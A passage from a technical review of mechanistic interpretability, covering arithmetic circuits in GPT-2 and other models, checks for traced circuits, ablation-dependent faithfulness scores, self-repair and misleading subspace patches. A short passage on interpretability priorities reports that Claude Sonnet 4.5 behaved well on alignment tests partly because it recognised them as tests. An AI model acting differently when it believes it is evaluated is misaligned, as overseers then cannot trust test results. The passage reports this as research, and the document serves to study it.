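| Through MLP layer 8 | Six heads in layers 5 to 8 |

The heads attend from the last position to the final two digits of the start year. Their outputs, read as scores for the vocabulary, raise "32" more than any other token. That would be a wrong answer, since the war must end after 1732, but the MLP layers use it as the threshold for which years to raise. MLP layers 9 and 10 raise the years above 32, and MLP layer 11 raises roughly the first 50 of them. MLP layer 8 works mainly through the later MLP layers. Patching its direct route to the logits lowered performance by 14 percent, while patching its routes through the other MLP layers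 lowered it by 39 percent. For MLP layer 10, the corresponding drops were 56 and 16 percent.

To check the circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave the original prompt to the connections in the circuit and the comparison prompt to everything else. The score was 72.7 percent, about 89 percent of the full model's. Swapping the two prompts gave a score of −36.6 percent.

The same circuit recovered 88.9 percent of performance on price ranges such as "$ 1732 to $ 17". But it also becomes active where it shouldn't. After "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 should predict an earlier year, but it uses the same components and predicts a later one. On "1732 is smaller than 17", it uses different components and just repeats "32". GPT-2 can therefore compare two years, but it is unreliable about when it does so.

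### How the late MLP layers make the comparison

No neuron can make the comparison alone, because a neuron always writes along the same direction. The start year can change how strongly it raises or lowers the endings, but not which ones. Several neurons together can do better. Suppose one neuron fires for start years above 30 and lowers endings up to 30, and another fires for start years above 60 and lowers endings from 31 to 60. For a start year of 45, only the first fires. For 70, both fire, and together they lower every ending up to 60. A cutoff at exactly 70 would take more neurons.

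MLP layer 10 seems to produce the greater-than pattern roughly by adding together the contributions of a small share of its 3,072 neurons. Most of the neurons had almost no effect on the task when patched. The ten most important ones, added together, gave an imperfect version of the pattern, and the top 100 or 200 gave a sharper one.

Hanna and colleagues also plotted the stream vectors entering these MLP layers along their two main directions, and found that the start years lay in order around a curve. Removing those directions barely changed performance, which suggests that the MLP layers don't depend on this order to compare years. Removing all the information about the start year that a linear method could find in the heads' outputs lowered the score only from 81.7 to 64.7 percent. The MLP layers might therefore contain something closer to a lookup table, with the later years memorised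 for each start year.

Dunefsky and colleagues revisited MLP layer 10 with a transcoder. The transcoder's most variable features took their input through head 9.1 from layer 0 features for two-digit numbers. Those connections also ranked among the strongest when computed from the weights alone, although two-digit numbers make up only 100 of more than 50,000 tokens. This route into MLP layer 10 is more direct than the path patching work had emphasised. The layer 10 features fire for start years in a certain range and make the years that follow more likely predictions.

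They then kept only the features or neurons whose activations varied most and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, features preserved more of the behaviour than neurons did. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance because it raised all years about equally. Even the full transcoder did not match the original model. Zeroing may have disadvantaged the neurons, since it removes any constant contributions that later layers rely on.

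Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports messier results from tracing the prompt with start year 1711 through a cross-layer transcoder. One feature contributed only for start years ending in 06 to 14, and another only for those ending in 11. A third promoted even years after odd ones, and in ordinary text it fired before the second half of contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons". Such narrow features would fit a lookup table, but cross-layer transcoders can represent a computation as a lookup table even when the model doesn't use one, and selecting features from a single prompt favours those specific to that prompt.

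### Adding on a circle

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and explained nearly all of its computation. The network reads "a b =" and predicts the sum at the last position. It has four heads, 512 MLP neurons and no layer normalisation. It works as follows:

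1. The embedding places each number on a circle, representing a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), with w = 2πk/113. The network uses five values of k, called key frequencies, so it has five circles.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two numbers using the trigonometric identities

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. The output weights give each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)) for each frequency and add up the scores. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.

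One frequency alone would not separate the candidates well. With k = 14, a candidate that is off by 8 still scores 0.998, but with k = 35 it scores −0.990, so the sum of the two scores rules it out.

The second step requires multiplying a function of a by a function of b. Attention can do this because a head multiplies its attention weight by what it copies. Each head here divides nearly all its attention between the two numbers, and the weight on a is close to

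A = 0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

where α and β are constants. The head multiplies this weight by a vector that depends on cos(wa) and sin(wa), which produces terms such as cos(wa) cos(wb). Two of the heads do this, each for one frequency. The other two copy the same information with weights that add up to 1, so their products cancel and together they simply make the embeddings larger. The MLP layer therefore has to form the products for the remaining three frequencies. Even in this simple network, attention does more than deliver the inputs.

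A formula made of such products at a single frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variation in activation for 433 of the 512 neurons. Replacing these neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 percent. Keeping just the ten directions in the MLP activations that represent the sine and cosine of the sum, two per frequency, halved the loss. Removing those ten directions made the network worse than guessing. An explanation rarely outperforms the original network, and this result suggests that what Nanda and colleagues left out was mostly noise. The main gap is that they fitted the formulas to the neurons' activations, so the formulas describe what the neurons compute but don't explain how a ReLU produces it.

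According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that some networks trained on the task learn a different algorithm, which they called "pizza" to distinguish it from this "clock", and that several algorithms can run in parallel.

### Multiplying without inverses

Multiplication is harder to explain this way because it can't always be undone. Modulo 15, both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 equal 12, so the product and one factor don't determine the other. The network for addition scores a candidate by subtracting it from the sum and checking for zero. The equivalent for multiplication would be to divide by the candidate, which is often impossible.

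In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to multiply modulo 165. They propose that the network sorts numbers by their greatest common divisor with 165, which gives eight classes. Numbers within a class can be divided by one another, but a different number may play the role of 1. Modulo 15, for example, 3, 6, 9 and 12 form a class in which multiplying by 6 changes nothing. Since 12 × 3 equals 6 modulo 15, multiplying by 3 undoes multiplying by 12 within this class. Once the network has identified the product's class, it could score a candidate much as the addition network does.

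Attention seems to help identify the class. One head's attention pattern follows the boundaries between classes, while the other three vary in finer periodic patterns within them. The MLP layer would then combine the two numbers. Scores calculated from the proposed algorithm explained 71 to 99 percent of the variance in the logits, depending on the class. But Chen and colleagues ran no interventions and did not work out how the neurons perform the multiplication. They therefore have good evidence for what the network represents, but much weaker evidence for how it gets its answers.

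### Addition in larger language models

A language model trained on ordinary text has to find the numbers in a question and identify the operation before it can calculate. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, studied questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?" in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They patched activations between each question and a second prompt with different numbers, one attention or MLP layer and one position at a time. At the last position, attention mattered most in layers 11 to 18, and the MLPs mattered most around layer 20.

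These effects could reflect information about either the inputs or the result. To separate the two, the researchers paired questions with different numbers but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The late MLP layers then had a much smaller effect, while the attention layers with the largest effects stayed the same. This is good evidence that attention carries the numbers to the last position and that MLP layers 19 and 20 write the result. Stolfo and colleagues confirmed the pattern in three other models with 2.8 or 7 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on questions with three numbers, which raised its accuracy to about 40 percent, and its late MLP layers developed a strong effect at the last position.

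They patched whole layers, so they could not show how the MLP layers calculate the result. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) summarises several later accounts, three of which are especially relevant here.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) describes a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the inputs or the result, such as a range of values, a remainder or certain digits. Suppose three neurons respond to 36 + 59, and each adds 1 to the logits of certain answers. One boosts numbers from 80 to 99, another boosts numbers ending in 5, and the third boosts numbers with a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The logit of 95 rises by 3 and those of 85 and 89 by only 2, so 95 gets the largest boost even though no neuron has calculated the sum.

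*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) finds that models represent numbers along a helix, a curve that circles an axis while moving steadily along it. Adding two numbers would then resemble the rotations in the modular addition network.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers through two parallel routes, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for finer detail. If one route narrows 36 + 59 to the nineties and the other gives a last digit of 5, only 95 fits. The sparse heads that He and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B also represent a number as a combination of ranges and last digits.

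### How far the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement may come from describing the same computation in different units. Suppose the helix makes one turn every ten numbers. A neuron that reads a direction across the circle fires for certain last digits, so it looks like a remainder heuristic. A neuron that reads along the axis fires above some threshold, so it looks like a range heuristic. The two routes in Haiku could also correspond to the axis and the circle. Sparse features can also split one continuous curve into many pieces, which makes a general mechanism look like a collection of special cases.

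The main disagreement is whether the model has one general operation for combining two numbers or many separate rules that happen to cover most cases. To test this, a researcher could move the representation of 36 along the helix to where 37 should be, leaving the text unchanged. If the model has a general operation, the answer should rise by 1 whatever the other number is, including for pairs that the researcher didn't use to find the helix, whereas with separate rules the change should work for only some pairs.

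The pattern of errors after ablation would also help. Removing one heuristic neuron should harm only the sums that match its pattern. Removing the circular part of the representation should cause wrong last digits across all sums but leave their approximate size intact. Finding a helix isn't enough to show that the model uses it, since GPT-2 small's representations of years also lay in order around a curve that turned out to matter little.

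Some arithmetic may not fit any of these accounts. The attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that check a stated sum such as "18+5=23" compare the numbers inside the attention score, so part of the calculation happens before an MLP layer receives the heads' output.

### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

Models often solve a problem in one form and fail on the same problem in another. Llama-3-8B, for example, correctly answered 97 percent of multiplication problems written as Python code, 75 percent of those written in symbols, and 65 percent of those written as word problems. Naganna and colleagues tested whether the model uses the same neurons in all three forms. For each form, they shortlisted neurons with attribution patching and ranked them with activation patching, then kept those that ranked highly in all three.

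The overlap was largest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. The researchers then mean-ablated all other MLP neurons from layer 16 on. For addition and subtraction, keeping 100 to 500 neurons per layer was enough to preserve nearly all of the correct answer's relative logit. Ablating only the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

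They also took problems that the model solved in one form but not as symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 percent of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. Smaller Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters showed similar trends.

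Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures come mostly from different activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The transfer experiment supports only part of this. A linear classifier can read the answer from the last position by layer 19, so the copied activations probably already contain it. Copying them shows that the same neurons can write the answer in each form, but it doesn't show what went wrong in the failed run, where an attention head might, for example, have moved the wrong number.

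The neurons' roles were also similar, but not identical, across forms. The researchers labelled each shared neuron by the patterns it responded to, using Nikankin and colleagues' categories. On average, two forms had about 75 percent of these labels in common, but only 31 percent of neurons had exactly the same labels in all three forms.

The experiments left every attention head intact, so they don't show whether the same heads deliver the numbers in each form. Mamidanna and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that the heads differ. A small set of attention connections carried the numbers to the last position for direct arithmetic but failed on word problems and code. The model may therefore collect the numbers through different routes but calculate with largely the same MLP neurons. Path patching from the heads to the shared neurons, separately for each form, would test this directly.

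## Checking a traced circuit and spotting a false one

A traced circuit should go through several checks, because a single score cannot show both that it contains enough to do the task and that it contains nothing unnecessary. Hanna and colleagues' greater-than circuit reproduced about 89 percent of GPT-2 small's score, so it contained enough to do the task. But it also contained a lot that it didn't need. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) removed about half of its connections, and it matched the model as well as before.

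### Five checks, in order

The first check is to measure faithfulness with everything outside the circuit ablated. A circuit that passes is sufficient for the behaviour under that kind of ablation. The full model also passes trivially, so a high score means little unless the circuit is small.

The next check is completeness, or whether the circuit includes all the heads the model uses for the task. ACDC, for example, may keep only one of two heads that do the same job. The resulting circuit is faithful, but ablating it leaves the behaviour intact because the other head still works. A simple test is therefore to ablate the circuit and see whether the model fails. Wang and colleagues used a stricter test for the IOI circuit. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared how each performed. If the circuit lacked the backup name movers, for example, removing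 the name movers would badly damage the circuit's performance but not the model's. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all, so researchers search for subsets where the two differ most. Passing is evidence that the circuit has not missed a major route.

To test minimality, or whether every part of a circuit contributes, researchers remove each part and check whether the circuit's performance changes. Redundant heads complicate this test too, because each looks unnecessary while the other is present. Wang and colleagues therefore counted a head as necessary if removing it changed performance after they had removed some of the others.

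The fourth check tests the circuit on prompts that weren't used to find it. Changing the names in the same sentence templates is an easier test than using new templates. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits traced on different variants of one task can share few connections and reproduce the model's behavior poorly on each other's prompts. If a circuit does work on new prompts, it is at least not just fitted to one set of sentences.

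All of these checks test which parts are in the circuit, but not the explanation of what each part does. Testing that explanation requires a prediction about an intervention nobody used to find the circuit. Gao and colleagues' prediction that a bracket-counting model would fail on long nested lists is a good example, because few other accounts of the circuit imply it. Predicting that ablating an important head will hurt performance is a much weaker test, since nearly every account implies that. For a route from a head to an MLP neuron, the prediction can specify how much the neuron's activation should fall when the head attends to a different name, and how much the answer's logit should then change.

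### The score depends on the ablation

Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovered 87 percent of the model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recomputed the figure with other reasonable procedures and got results that ranged from below 0 to above 100 percent. They list six choices that a researcher has to make:

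- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections or entire paths
- which replacement values to use
- whether to treat token positions separately
- whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

Seven earlier studies that they compared had used seven different combinations.

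On IOI, ablating connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than respecting the positions in the circuit. Ablating connections at specific positions, the procedure closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, gave the most awkward result, a median score well over 100 percent.

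The share of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether you average across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89 percent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200, which average to 138. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order would have given them a substantially higher figure.

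Averages also hid large differences between prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores were consistently higher for one order of the names than for the other. That fits the later finding that GPT-2 small uses partly different signals for the two orders, but it also means a good average can come from errors that cancel out. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the mean.

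They argue that the choice of ablation helps to define the task, so they don't conclude that one ablation is right. A toy model shows why. Tracr compiles a program into a small transformer's weights, so the true computation is known. In one such model, which outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x", a connection into an attention head matters only because it carries the tokens' positions. Positions are the same on every prompt of a given length, so resampling from another prompt of that length changes nothing and the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the positions, which makes the same connection look essential.

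Conmy and colleagues tested three automatic search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, though all three relied on resampling or an approximation of it. None fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues tested against the resampling circuit instead and adapted two of the methods to score connections. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

For IOI, the same choice decides whether the circuit should include the components that make the model expect a name at all. Later work has solved parts of the problem. Li and Janson's optimal ablation reduces the damage caused by misleading replacement values. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark makes scores comparable by applying one fixed procedure to every search method, but researchers still have to decide what that procedure should measure.

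### Published circuits under formal tests

Shi and colleagues turned three of the checks into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two were compiled Tracr circuits, and two were the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small. Researchers had found the other two, an induction circuit and a circuit for completing variable names in Python documentation, in very small transformers.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the full model. If the two are interchangeable, each should score higher on about half the prompts, within 10 percentage points. The independence test ablates the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's score still varies with the full model's score across prompts. If it does, some information relevant to the task lies outside the circuit.

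Testing minimality requires knowing how much change to expect from removing a useless connection. To estimate this, researchers added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the connections that path introduced, and recorded the change. They repeated this 10,000 times for each of the two GPT-2 circuits. A connection in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it makes no more difference than removing most of these random additions.

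| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled (two) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Removing about 20 percent of the IOI circuit's connections had little effect on faithfulness. Faithfulness rose and fell as more connections were removed, probably because some belong to heads that make the right answer less likely.

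These results are less damning than they look in the table. The equivalence test doesn't measure the size of the gap between circuit and model, so a circuit that scored 1 percent below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. The IOI and greater-than circuits were also significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90 percent as many connections as the whole model. Ablating any of the four published circuits did more harm than ablating an equally large random circuit drawn from outside it.

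A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data fail to show a difference, so a bad circuit can pass. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this would happen. They also found that ablation effects alone can mislead. On the IOI and greater-than tasks, ablating the entire model with values from a comparison prompt did less damage than ablating just the circuit. This did not happen with zero ablation.

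### Self-repair

When researchers ablate a head, later components may change what they write and make up for the loss. McGrath and colleagues explored this in 2023, under the name Hydra effect, by ablating whole attention layers on factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = (change in the right token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

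If a head adds 0.5 to the logit directly, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the model has repaired the other 0.3. In several model families, including Pythia, many heads in later layers showed some repair on the 2 percent of tokens where their direct effect was largest. The amount varied greatly from token to token, even for one head. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating the head raised the logit.

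Some of this repair needs no response from any other head or neuron. Write S for the final normalisation scale before the ablation, S′ for the scale after it, L for the original logit, and ΔDE for the change in the head's direct effect. If every other component's output stays the same, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × L + (S/S′) × ΔDE

A head that supports the right token tends to write in the same direction as other components that support it, so removing its output usually shortens the stream vector and lowers the scale. Suppose L is 15, ΔDE is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the 2 percent change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution, and the logit falls by only 0.21.

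For one head in Pythia-160M, the scale shrank on 91 percent of the selected tokens under resampling, 99 percent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Averaged across many layers, normalisation made up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat the 30 percent figure as a rough indication because they had to cap the percentage at 0 and 100 on each token to keep extreme values from dominating the average.

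MLP neurons cause another part of the repair, and this part suggests that an MLP layer reads a head's output. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the right token's logit, and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7. Rushing and Nanda, following McGrath and colleagues, call the subtraction erasure. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A researcher who ranks heads by ablation would put this head below one that adds 0.4 with no erasure, and might leave it out of the circuit. The connection to the neuron would then be missing from the trace, although path patching through that neuron alone would show an effect of 0.7.

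A few neurons often account for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron of the 11,008 in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases examined. But the neurons responsible change with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16 percent of tokens, so a list of these neurons from one prompt is a poor guide to the next.

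Attention heads also compensate for each other's ablation. In the IOI circuit, the two negative name movers suppress a name less once researchers ablate the heads that promoted it. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) attributes 39 percent of the self-repair after name-mover ablation to these two heads. The backup name movers work by a different mechanism.

Nobody has shown why models behave this way. One idea is that each layer corrects the errors that remain in the stream's current estimate of the answer, so a later head does a job if an earlier one hasn't. Two findings support this: the backup name movers also move names on ordinary text, and they start doing so on IOI when given the stream that the name movers normally read. But previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. Some repair may also be just a side effect of putting the model in a state it never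 reaches by itself, as the normalisation example suggests.

Imperfect repair is often tolerable when finding circuits because a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stay near the top of a ranking even when ablation understates their effects. Borderline components are more likely to be missed. Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the normalisation scale fixed, using path patching, or avoiding zero ablation. Comparing a head's direct effect with its total effect also takes little compute, and a large gap shows where to look for later components that use its output.

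### Patches that use a dormant pathway

Self-repair makes a real connection look weak. Patching a direction instead of a whole component can do the reverse and produce a convincing effect through a pathway that the model doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden neurons. The first copies the input x, but nothing reads it. The second is always zero, although the output would respond to it. The third also copies x and does the real work:

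h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

If the original input is 1 and the other input is 5, their activations differ by 4 in the first neuron and by 0 in the second. Patching along the direction halfway between these two neurons adds 2 to each. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for the other input, so the direction appears to carry x to the output. But patching the first two neurons completely gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, the original value. Patching along the direction changes the output only because it uses variation in the first neuron, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second, which is normally inactive.

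An MLP layer with thousands of neurons offers many such combinations, and a search for the direction that best changes the answer doesn't exclude them. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recounts that patching one misleading MLP direction in the IOI task lowered the logit difference by 46.7 percent, while patching the whole MLP layer raised it by 8 percent. Checking that the patch is small doesn't reveal the problem, because a patch along one direction is never larger than the full difference between the two activations. In the toy network it is half as large.

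Makelov and colleagues recommend removing the part of the direction that later layers can't read and patching along the rest. In the toy network, this leaves only the second neuron, which is zero on both inputs, so the effect disappears. If the effect remains, the direction is probably genuine. They also compare how much the readable and unreadable parts vary across natural prompts, since a dormant part hardly varies.

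Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. Their reply has some merit, because a model may store the same information in many neurons and read only some of them, so a genuine direction can have a part that nothing reads. An effect larger than that of patching the whole layer doesn't prove an illusion either, because other parts of the layer may normally cancel it. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that the direction Makelov and colleagues accepted as genuine also had a larger effect than patching everything at the same place. The disagreement matters less if the claim is only that a direction can control the model. But a trace is supposed to show the route the model took on its own, so an effect that disappears when the unread part is removed should count against the direction.

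### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit could pass every check above, and a different circuit could pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained MLPs on simple Boolean functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the behaviour, and several interpretations that fitted a single circuit. When they started from an algorithm and looked for it inside the network, they also found that different algorithms passed the causal tests, and that one algorithm could match several sets of directions.

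Some of this ambiguity comes from redundancy, which the completeness check can catch. Ambiguity about meaning is harder to remove. A neuron that fires only when two inputs are both true might compute "A and B" or "at least two inputs are true". With only two inputs, these are the same function. Adding a third input would distinguish them, but that goes beyond the original task. This is one reason held-out prompts and new interventions are useful.

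It is unclear how far the result carries over to language models. They have many more components, and so more possible circuits, but they also handle far more text, which gives researchers more chances to tell rival explanations apart. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires several complementary kinds of evidence for an explanation. Until such evidence exists, the safest claims are those that hold in all the surviving circuits. For example, if every circuit includes a connection from a particular head to a particular MLP layer, that connection is better supported than any single circuit.

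A language model may also use several mechanisms for what researchers call one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* therefore groups prompts by how similarly the model processes them and looks for a circuit for each group. It treats the groups as hypotheses and tests whether each circuit reproduces the model's behavior better on its own group than on the others.

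### Whether complete circuits should be the aim

These problems have made some researchers doubt that complete circuits are worth pursuing. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities listed the field's unsolved problems in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025). Within two years, contributors from both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had announced a change of direction.

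In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team had been disappointed by its own and other people's progress. The obstacles it listed included superposition, persistent errors in learned features, and self-repair, which prevents clean results from interventions. The team now prefers to start from a concrete problem, try the simplest method first, and judge the work by whether it solves the problem.

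Its main example is a safety audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had misbehaved in 0 percent of alignment tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They had derived the direction from a single pair of prompts and had no circuit for the behaviour.

Anthropic followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully but now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to catch problems by reading their output. Another is the need to explain the growing number of real incidents in which AI systems took unwanted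 actions.

Neither team has rejected the older aim of explaining a model completely. Google DeepMind calls it "one bet among several" and concedes that it might succeed with more time and investment. The argument for it is that a complete explanation could in principle reveal what a model would do on prompts nobody has thought to test, whereas a partial one covers only the prompts somebody examined. Researchers still pursue this goal through work on weight-sparse transformers and on splitting a model's weights into simple pieces, in models far smaller than the ones companies deploy.

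The main disagreement is about how to measure progress. Google DeepMind argues that even ambitious work should be judged by its results on practical tasks, and that a lower reconstruction error is weak evidence that anyone understands the model better. It accepts predictions about interventions as such tasks, so a well-tested circuit would qualify. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 shows that controlling a behaviour can require very little tracing. Finding the cause of an incident requires more, because a direction that changes the behaviour through a dormant pathway would lead investigators to the wrong cause. They need a correct account of the route behind that one action, though they may not need a circuit for the whole model.

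### Symptoms of a false or incomplete trace

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness is well above 100 percent | The circuit omits components that work against the right answer | Add the strongest negative components and check both logits separately |
| Faithfulness changes sharply with the ablation | The ablations define different tasks, or one of them misleads later layers | Decide what the circuit should explain, then resample from matched prompts |
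| The average is good but single prompts vary widely | Errors cancel, or the model uses several mechanisms | Group the prompts and trace each group separately |
| Ablating the circuit leaves the behaviour intact | The circuit misses a redundant route | Ablate the circuit, then search the rest of the model for what still produces the answer |
| A head has a large direct effect, but ablating it changes little | Self-repair | Fix the normalisation scale and all later outputs, then release them one at a time |
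| Patching a direction works, but patching the whole layer does not | A dormant pathway, or cancellation within the layer | Remove the part of the direction that later layers cannot read, and patch again |
| Removing many connections changes nothing | The circuit is too large, or contains interchangeable parts | Remove connections in groups and compare with random additions |
| The circuit fails on reworded prompts | The trace fits one template | Trace the new wording and keep the connections that both circuits share |
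| The trace stops at error nodes | The learned features miss part of the activation | Trace the same step through neurons |
| Two different circuits pass every check | The evidence does not single out one explanation | Find an intervention for which they predict different results |
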